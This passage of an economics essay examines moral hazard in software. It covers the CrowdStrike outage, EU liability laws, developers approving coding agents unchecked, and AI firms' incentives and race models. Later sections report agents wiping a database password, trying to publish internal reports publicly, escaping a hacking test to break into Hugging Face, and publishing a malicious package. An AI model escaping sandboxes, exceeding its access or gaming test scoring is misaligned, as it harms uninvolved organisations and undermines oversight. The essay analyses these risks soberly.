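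CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, but not these smaller updates, which went out without a staged rollout. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its preliminary review. By then, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download a correction, so someone had to repair each one by hand. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the cost to affected companies at an estimated $5.4 billion.

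If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of those computers, 85,000 would have crashed, causing $54 million in damage at the same average cost. Attackers can exploit the delay when security updates are staged, which is a reasonable argument against staging them. But this fault crashed computers so soon after they received the update that even an hour's trial with a small group would have revealed it. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts, and customers can now choose when and where to install these updates.

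### Who paid for the outage

The outage disrupted banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Among American airlines, Delta suffered the most. It cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, and estimated its losses at over $500 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

CrowdStrike paid much less. *Commitments and Contingencies*, in CrowdStrike's annual report for the year to January 2026, lists expenses from the incident of $60.1 million in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next, after insurance. The total is about 3 percent of the estimated $5.4 billion. It excludes the benefits CrowdStrike offered to keep its customers, any business it lost, and anything courts may still order it to pay.

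It also leaves out the shareholders' losses. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's share price fell by 32 percent in 11 days, wiping out $25 billion of market value. The shares later recovered, but nobody could have counted on that. An executive with most of her savings in CrowdStrike shares would have had a strong reason to insist on a staged rollout if she had foreseen this, which suggests an honest mistake rather than a knowing gamble.

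Some shareholders sued CrowdStrike, alleging that its executives put "speed over everything else" and citing former employees who said that the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in January 2026, finding that the shareholders had not made a plausible case that anyone intended to defraud them. They did not appeal. The ruling leaves open whether CrowdStrike was careless in testing its updates.

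Delta's lawsuit addresses that question more directly by accusing CrowdStrike of gross negligence. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike released the update without staged deployment or Delta's consent. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. CrowdStrike has sued Delta in return, and both cases were still pending in June 2026.

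Soon after the outage, CrowdStrike's lawyers wrote to Delta that the companies' contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. If that cap holds, CrowdStrike would owe Delta less than 2 percent of the loss Delta claims. The accusation of gross negligence matters partly because courts often refuse to enforce such caps in cases of gross negligence.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated computer systems and say that the airline refused offers of help. They may have a point, since United cancelled only about 1,500 flights. If CrowdStrike had to cover all its customers' losses, they would have less reason to maintain backup systems, which would be moral hazard on the customers' part. But hardly any customer could have prevented the first crash.

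Passengers have done worse in court than Delta. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal judge dismissed their claims against the company in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in September 2026. Delta can afford years of litigation over $500 million, but a passenger stranded overnight has little hope of compensation except through a class action.

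Businesses have had other ways to recover their losses. CrowdStrike reimbursed United for some of its costs, and United and one of its insurers are now in court over how to count that money, as View from the Wing's *United Wants Insurance To Reimburse Miles And Vouchers From CrowdStrike Outage* explains.

### Why insecure software sells

The crash could damage CrowdStrike's reputation because everybody knew its update had caused it. But when software is insecure, customers may not discover the weakness for years, and may never learn which product let an attacker in. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as many security problems as bad technology.

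Buyers cannot judge how secure a program is, so they will pay no more for a secure program than for one that merely claims to be secure. A company that spends money on security therefore can't charge more for it, just as the mortgage lender couldn't charge investors more for a $500 check they couldn't see.

Being early also matters a great deal in software. People want the program their friends and colleagues already use, and they are reluctant to switch once they have learned it, so a small lead can grow into control of the market. Suppose an early launch raises a company's chance of winning a $1 billion market from 20 percent to 50 percent. The early launch is then worth $300 million to the company. If it also led to a security failure that cost the company $50 million and its customers $1 billion, the company would still come out ahead.

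Anderson therefore thought Microsoft's reputed habit of shipping a product first and getting it right by the third version was perfectly rational. A company with a new operating system also has to attract developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder, so it makes sense to leave most of the security until later, when the developers have no other platform to move to.

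A typical software licence offers the program "as is" and denies responsibility for any damage, or caps compensation at roughly what the customer paid. Under such a cap, the seller would bear about 1 percent of a $5,000 loss caused by a $50 program. Some limit is reasonable, because a seller can't know whether a customer will use the program to write letters or to run a hospital. Volunteers who give software away would probably stop if they had to insure its users. But these reasons hardly justify such a low limit for a large company that sells security software to hospitals.

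Anderson's best evidence that liability affects security came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less, even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. Still, it fits the theory well, because American banks could not blame their customers and had to find out what was going wrong.

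### Two European laws

The European Union has passed two laws that limit how much risk software companies can leave with other people. The first is the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the company refuses to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court will presume that the product was defective. A company can also be liable for failing to provide an update that the product needed to remain safe. It can't use a licence to exclude its liability under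 the directive.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Both periods are longer than the seven-year clawbacks for British bankers, so companies have more reason to think about long-term harm.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive would not have helped Delta in 2024, or a passenger who missed a wedding. A patient might have had a claim if a crashed hospital computer caused an injury and the patient could show the connection. Those who bore the estimated $5.4 billion in losses would still have borne most of it.

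The second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets minimum security standards for hardware and software. As a regulation, it applies directly, without national legislation. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident, or that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72.

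Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Companies must not sell products with known weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and must normally provide security fixes for at least five years. If security fixes install automatically, users must be able to postpone them, much as CrowdStrike's customers can now hold back its smaller updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

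Under the act, regulators can fine a company before its product has hurt anybody, which is useful if the harm would be rare or hard to trace. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the act does not provide compensation.

Products that meet the standards will carry the CE mark, already familiar from toys and kettles. The mark should make it a little easier for buyers to tell secure software from insecure software, though most manufacturers will be allowed to assess their own products.

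## Developers who adopt AI agents at others' risk

The two European laws regulate companies, but part of the risk in those companies' products now depends on choices that individual developers make. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a command line or a browser to carry out tasks. If a developer tells it to fix a bug, it may read dozens of files, run commands and rewrite code. Many agents ask for permission before doing something that could cause damage. The developer can read each request, approve it unread, approve a whole class of actions in advance or switch the requests off. She also decides what the agent can access, which may be one folder or the company's live systems.

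Reading an agent's permission requests is tedious. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software workers for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A developer who stops reading the requests can finish more work or go home earlier. If the agent then deletes live data, her employer pays for the repairs and its customers lose the service. She may lose her job, but most of the loss would fall on others.

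AI agents also make more work for other people, even when nothing goes wrong. Reviewers, the colleagues who check code before it joins the product, have more of it to read. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a 2026 study, found that reviewers wrote more comments on proposals from four out of five agents than on people's proposals. Open-source maintainers, who look after free software and are often volunteers, do the same checking on code from strangers.

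Shortcuts in code create technical debt, which is future work that passes to whoever inherits the code. Anderson, Parker and Tan interviewed developers and executives for *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) and heard that managers rarely approve time to reduce this debt. Like the factory manager who puts off a repair, the developer who took the shortcuts may have changed jobs before anyone has to deal with the debt.

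### A rare accident repeated 10,000 times

At a hypothetical firm, 200 developers each save $500 worth of time a week by letting an agent work unchecked. Each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per week of causing a $10 million incident, which is an expected loss of $1,000 a week, twice what the developer saves. Over a 50-week year, the developers together save $5 million and cause an expected $10 million of damage.

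If a developer can lose at most a job worth $100,000 to her, she bears 1 percent of the loss, and her expected loss is $10 a week. The practice would stop being profitable for her only if she bore at least half of the loss.

She will not learn of the risk from her own experience either. She has about a 0.5 percent chance of causing an incident during the year, or one expected incident in 200 years of work. The firm has about a 63 percent chance of at least one incident, because its developers take the risk 10,000 times between them. If only one developer causes an incident, the other 199 each still have a year of apparent evidence that the practice is safe, and normalization of deviance could easily begin this way.

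The firm may also be misled, because it has a 37 percent chance of getting through the year without an incident and seeing $5 million of savings and no cost.

The conclusion depends heavily on the odds, which nobody knows. If the weekly chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $100 per developer, and working unchecked would be worth it for everyone as a group.

### How carefully developers check

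Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests, and that a quarter of sessions start with the checks off. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But in a test that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may do better when real systems are at risk.

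Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. Reviewing code will not reveal that an agent read a file of passwords while writing it. Only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions, so in many cases nobody could find out about such an action later.

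Some of this looks more like habit than moral hazard. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 34 percent of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would not read anything. Familiarity lowers a developer's estimate of *p*, the chance of a loss, and a deadline raises *b*, her gain from the shortcut, but neither changes the share of the loss she bears.

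In the same survey, 31 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Moral hazard alone would make developers more careful on personal projects, since they bear most of the loss on their own computers. However, an employer's systems usually hold more worth protecting, and developers can also be careful for the sake of their jobs or colleagues.

Other results fit moral hazard better. Among the developers that Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70 percent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't know of one. If developers skipped close review because they were unaware of the danger, those who knew of a problem should have skipped it less often. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters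 because heavy users probably hear of more problems. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people, also reported giving approval without close review more often than other developers did.

These are weak grounds for accusing anyone of knowingly endangering others. Only 46 people in the comparison knew of no problems, and someone who hears about another person's leaked password learns little about the odds of a disaster.

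Experienced users may also supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent. Stepping in when something looks wrong is reasonable when an agent's mistakes can be undone, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent a mistaken e-mail to a customer.

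### More code, but not many more releases

If unchecked agents were filling products with faults, studies of companies and open-source projects might show it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes it part of the product.

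By April 2026, the 564 developers who were active for at least three months were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of the increase was a company-wide trend. The researchers accounted for this by comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, and found that AI was associated with a 1.46-fold increase.

Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and the proportion that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent. Developers also followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. These results are evidence against hidden harm, at least for faults that people notice within weeks.

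But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, it now handled about 310, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. He and his colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality, because their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also miss a rare disaster, since one $10 million incident among the study's 196,212 pull requests would hardly change any average.

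Much of the extra code developers produce with AI tools doesn't reach the public. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers using every type of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved changes to code), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use didn't.

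Demirer and colleagues think that stages that still need people, such as reviewing, hold back the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, because code that nobody uses can harm hardly anyone, and the bottleneck may also be a safeguard. But the figures imply that a typical release now contains about twice as many commits, so whoever approves it has more to check. The study could measure quality only indirectly, using indicators such as downloads and ratings.

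*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) measured quality more directly by comparing open-source projects that adopted agents with similar projects that didn't. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36 percent and lines of code added by 77 percent. In 167 projects that had already used AI in their code editors, the gains were small and soon disappeared.

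In both groups, however, the code became about 35 percent more complex, meaning harder for a person to follow. Automated warnings about possible faults rose by about 18 percent, although in the second group the rise could be due to chance. Projects that already used AI therefore seem to have taken on lasting problems for a brief gain. Agents may not have caused all of the increase in complexity, since the code in those projects was already more complex than expected two months before they adopted agents.

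Which agent a developer uses may matter more than whether they use one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests and followed the merged ones for 90 days. On several measures, quality and maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people.

Open-source projects also seem to have become more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent by February 2026, close to the 14 percent for people's pull requests. Projects that skipped some reviews did so much more often for tests than for bug fixes, which suggests that they considered the risk. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that nobody except the contributor reviewed or commented on 79 percent of the merged changes that people made with AI. Review may therefore have improved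 for work that agents submit themselves, but not for work that people submit with an agent's help.

### Accidents and unapproved use

In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted a first-person account of an accident in which a developer who enjoyed giving agents more and more freedom let one into their live systems on Google's cloud service. The agent promptly wiped a database password and locked the network. The developer called running agents with the checks off "dangerous and stupid". Some people simply like to see how far they can go, and moral hazard is a poor explanation for this accident because the developer described the systems as their own and knew that the practice was risky.

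Anthropic has described near misses involving AI agents used by its own staff. When an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public website. Another agent tried to delete work in progress on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped both. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the check, so they don't show how often such incidents happen.

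A company can study its accidents only if it knows about them. When a developer uses an agent that her employer has not approved, the employer doesn't know there is anything to inspect. This is a clear case of hidden action in Holmstrom's model. The developer keeps the time she saves, while the employer and its customers bear the loss if the tool's maker leaks their data. If something goes wrong, she also has a reason to conceal the cause, which would keep her colleagues from learning from it.

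Unapproved use is hard to measure because people who hide it from their employer may also hide it from researchers. Official records can miss AI use even in a company that encourages it. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for unlimited use of AI tools, yet some of the work it labelled as AI-written came from tools that its usage logs did not cover. Some of those tools may have been approved, but a company that cannot see which tools its developers use will struggle to restrict what those tools can do.

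A strict ban on AI agents could make this worse by giving developers more reason to hide their use. If the employer instead provides a good tool with sensible limits, developers gain little by using a different one.

### When the employer demands AI

Many developers don't make this choice freely. He and colleagues note that Shopify, an online shopping company, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Such orders raise *b*, because using the agent helps a developer keep her job. They may also lower *s*, because she can say she did what her managers asked.

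The employer then knowingly accepts the risk to itself, or at least had a chance to consider it, but its customers did not have that chance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also predicts trouble when an employer sets a target for pull requests but not for care. The evidence from the company with the doubling target is mixed. Developers could have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. Output also changed little when the company gave the order and rose mainly as each developer gained experience with AI. These results make it unlikely that developers were just gaming the target.

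But reviewing suffered. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The target did not count reviews, so a manager who looked only at the target would have seen a complete success.

Employers could also be more selective about where they require AI. At this company, adopting it raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but only by about 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues consider AI riskier in old systems, especially when junior developers use it, because new code can interfere with parts that nobody fully understands. Requiring AI everywhere therefore pushes developers to use it on older code, where it helps less and may do more damage.

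### Restricted defaults and isolated environments

Defenders of agents can reply that developers do not have to choose between speed and safety if they run the agent in an isolated environment, a separate workspace where it cannot reach live systems or real customer data. If the agent deletes everything there, the developer starts again from a copy.

Suppose such an environment reduces each of the 200 developers' weekly savings from $500 to $400 and cuts the chance of an incident by 90%. The expected loss from each developer's week of using the agent falls from $1,000 to $100. The net result for everyone together changes from an expected loss of $500 to an expected gain of $300.

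The developer herself is still better off without the restriction. Because she bears only 1 percent of the loss, she would give up $100 of her time to reduce her expected loss from $10 to $1. An employer that wants the restriction should therefore make it the default. The survey by Wu and colleagues supports this, since it found that developers who gave agents more independence were no more likely to use safeguards.

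Developers would probably accept such limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent were more willing to grant access in a controlled or isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more independence, over half of the answers were firm limits, visible actions or reversible mistakes. Written instructions may also help. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that quality fell less where teams stored instructions for agents with their code.

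Isolation has limits, because someone still has to release the finished code, and an agent sent to diagnose a fault in a live system needs some access to it. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention in a controlled environment, which is sensible only if the environment really is controlled. Isolation can also fail, as it did when AI companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests.

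When an agent needs real access, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that constant requests lead people to ignore warnings or grant too much. Anthropic addresses this by having software check each action, which became the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. In its test, the software let through about 11 percent of the dangerous commands, while human testers let through about 86 percent. By that measure, the software would remain safer than human review unless it encouraged people to let agents attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic also says that business customers' employees who use the software ship about 25 percent more pull requests. But Anthropic sells the product, and early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

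An employer could also require human approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8 percent of agents' actions in its data on how customers use its models in their own software. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would receive about eight approval requests, few enough that they might actually read them. However, the estimate came from Anthropic's own model, and the scheme works only if software can recognize an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

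## What AI companies and their staff gain, and who bears the risk

A developer who lets an AI agent work unchecked relies on a model that someone else trained and tested, usually a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The leaders of these companies tell the public that their work might end in catastrophe, which mortgage lenders didn't do before the crash. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that even a fairly low chance of AI causing human extinction was unacceptable, according to ynet's *סם אלטמן* (2026). He doubted that anyone could calculate the chance precisely, but said that whether it was 10, 8 or 6 percent, it placed an enormous responsibility on everyone.

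It is therefore hard to argue that these leaders think their work is safe. They continue anyway, and they and their staff stand to gain a lot of money.

### What staff stand to gain

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that employees' combined stake was worth about $232 billion at that price, an average of roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The average is misleading because the earliest employees hold so much of the total. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each and as many as 2,800 held more than $10 million. If so, the typical employee's stake was worth around $10 million.

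Another firm, Sacra, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. It counted only vested shares, which employees have already earned the right to keep, and this explains part of the difference. Both estimates come from models because Anthropic did not publish what each person owns.

How much an employee gains depends largely on when they joined. *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* (Weinberg) reports that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million of stock on average once the options vested. Staff who aren't scientists can gain too. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described shares as a major part of the pay.

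OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but its staff have sold theirs to investors. About 600 of them sold $6.6 billion worth in October 2025, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others received an average of $8.3 million. 李 reports in *IPO前再套现* that OpenAI completed another sale of about $7 billion in August 2026.

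Dagens PS calculated in *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) that OpenAI's 110 employees in London earned an average of £791,000 in 2025, nearly 20 times the median for a full-time British worker. They also received shares that the company valued at £1.5 million per person.

Staff at these companies can also feel that they are making history, and they may find that feeling harder to give up than a salary. Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official who spent three months at Anthropic in 2024, told Weinberg that everyone there knew the work was "a door to the future".

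Some of the money will go to charity. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*). Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic will add three times the amount they pledge (Mint, *Anthropic IPO windfall*). These pledges reduce an employee's private gain, but she still has a reason to want a higher share price, because it means more money for the causes she supports.

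### What shares do to the incentive

Shares give employees a stake in their company's future, much as risk retention gives the packager of a mortgage security a stake in how the loans perform. If a scandal halves the share price, an employee with $10 million in shares loses $5 million, so she has good reason to prevent one.

But she shares only in the company's own losses. Suppose her company is worth $1.5 trillion, and releasing a model early would raise that by 5 percent but also carry a 1 percent chance of an accident that bankrupts the company and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. She can expect to gain about $500,000 and lose about $100,000. The shareholders together can expect a net gain of about $60 billion, while everyone else can expect to lose $100 billion.

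An employee's stake also shrinks as she sells her shares. After most share offerings, employees must wait three to six months before selling. Anthropic allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35 percent after its annual results. An employee who sells the full 45 percent still has a lot to lose, but she keeps the money from the sale whatever happens to the company, like the executives who sold shares before Bear Stearns collapsed. If a model's harm takes five years to appear, she may have sold everything by then.

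Early sales also have a safety advantage, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign or annoy her manager. Employees with unvested options are in a weaker position because they normally lose those options if they leave. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's options carried $119 billion in paper gains, about $46 billion of it on unvested options.

### Harm to outsiders so far

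In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organization that investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

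At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests it had misconfigured. According to Anadolu Agency, one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Companies test models for dangerous abilities partly to protect the public, so these incidents were not simply the result of shortcuts taken for profit. But the organizations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part. The developers chose how securely to isolate their agents, and outsiders suffered some of the harm when the isolation failed. The delay at OpenAI also fits a pattern in the software industry, where companies are slower to notice harm to others than harm to themselves.

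These victims found out what had happened to them and who was responsible, but many of the harms that experts fear would be harder to trace. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, and could see one another's reasons before revising their answers. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.

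Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, but strictly speaking, most of it is an externality, because the public has no contract with AI companies.

The experts rated competition between developers as the most severe risk, tied with dangerous abilities in the models. On average, they gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. Nobody can yet check these estimates against experience.

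### A loss that staff would share

A banker who sold bad mortgages could lose her job and still live comfortably, but if an AI system killed everyone, the people who built it would die too. This difference, the largest between AI and the financial cases, seems to rule out moral hazard, since no employer or government could absorb such a loss on anyone's behalf.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, argues that people may create such systems even if they know about the risk and care about humanity. In one example, a woman deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model so far thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it threatens humanity. She values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as her career. The expected loss from deploying the model is therefore worth less than a tenth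 of her career to her. Cancelling the project would set her career back by more than that, so she goes ahead. She would sacrifice her whole career to avoid the 1 percent risk only if she valued humanity's future at more than 100 careers.

In another example, a client can pay $10,000 for a human lawyer or $100 for an AI lawyer. She believes AI lawyers are gradually taking power away from humanity, but her own use of one would contribute so little to this that she won't pay an extra $9,900 to avoid it.

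The argument is strongest when each person contributes only a little to the danger. An engineer who would accept a 1 percent chance of death for $100,000 values her life at $10 million. If her work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million, her own expected loss is $10. If everyone else values their lives as she does, the expected loss to the world's 8 billion people is $80 billion. Her share of that loss, *s*, is one 8-billionth, even though extinction would kill her too.

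She is uninsured, but she has almost as little selfish reason to be careful as an insured person. The problem therefore looks more like an externality than like moral hazard in the strict sense.

The result is very different if she cares even slightly about strangers. If she values each of their lives at a thousandth of her own, or $10,000, then the same one-in-a-million risk is as bad for her as losing $80 million, which is more than most Anthropic employees own. AI Impacts avoids this result by assuming that people do not value humanity's survival radically more than their other interests. That seems right for most people, who don't feel billions of deaths billions of times as strongly as one. It may be wrong for people who went into AI because they worried about extinction.

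An employee may also find the risk easier to take if she thinks somebody else will build the same system anyway, since she would then lose her job by refusing without saving anyone. The timing makes it easier too, because she is paid this month and the disaster may be decades away.

All this concerns the worst case. A smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that shut down hospitals in another country, might leave the staff of an AI company unharmed. They would then be in much the same position as the banker.

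The company has even less reason than its staff to treat extinction as special. It cannot lose more than everything it owns, so extinction costs it no more than bankruptcy does. Suppose it can move slowly, with a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt, or quickly, with a 10 percent chance of destroying the world. If it cares only about money and its value is otherwise the same, it will move quickly.

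### Why caution is expensive in a race

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company buyouts. He expected trouble when funding became scarce, but a bank that stopped lending early would have lost business to its rivals straight away. He resigned that November as Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages mounted.

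*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this kind of pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

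In one example, two teams know each other's skill, one leads by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If both choose full safety, the leader wins and the follower gets 0.5. But the follower can win the race by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which raises its payoff to almost 0.8. The leader then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the follower has a reason to cut further.

The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to go below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2, because it brings a 40 percent chance of an outcome that the follower values at 0.5. The leader therefore wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. It would have won even if neither team had cut safety, so the cuts only made disaster more likely.

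With two such teams, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* falls to 0.2, the follower minds losing so little that the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and his colleagues found that adding more teams, or giving teams better information about one another's skill, can increase the danger.

The model assumes that the race ends when the first team finishes, and that this team gets everything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this speculative, since companies may go on competing year after year. The paper also points out that being first is not always an advantage, because later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes. If being first brings little advantage in AI, companies have less reason to cut corners.

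Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. At the time of their paper, AI companies faced much weaker rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few governments had begun to turn some practices into law. They also reported that 12 companies published or updated safety plans in 2025.

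### When rivals can afford to be careful

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked for conditions under which competing companies would choose to be careful. Suppose two companies earn $10 billion each if both are careful and $4 billion each if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns $2 billion and its careless rival earns $12 billion. Each company earns $2 billion more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both will be careless and each will earn $6 billion less than if both had been careful.

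Trust does not help here, because even a company that is certain its rival will be careful earns more by being careless. But if customers start to avoid any company that is less careful than its rival, so that the careless one earns only $9 billion, trust begins to matter. Each company should then be careful if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

They identified five things that make cooperation more likely. Two appear in this example, namely more trust and less to gain from being careless when others are careful. The other three are that companies earn more when all are careful, lose less when they alone are careful, and suffer more when all are careless. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. This works only if they can detect the cheating, which is difficult when the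 work happens in private.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company might also be careless unintentionally, because it fails to foresee what will happen if it invests too little in safety.

Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. Bad advice costs an agency money or damages its reputation. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Each agency therefore generally spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

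The supplier has a weaker incentive to make the model safer, because it recovers only part of the agencies' benefit through the fees it negotiates. For example, an improvement that costs $1 million might save ten agencies $200,000 each. If the supplier could recover only 40 percent of those savings, it would receive $800,000, which is less than the improvement costs, so it would not make it. Tsoy found that a legal minimum standard would increase spending on safety, although a strict one could reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

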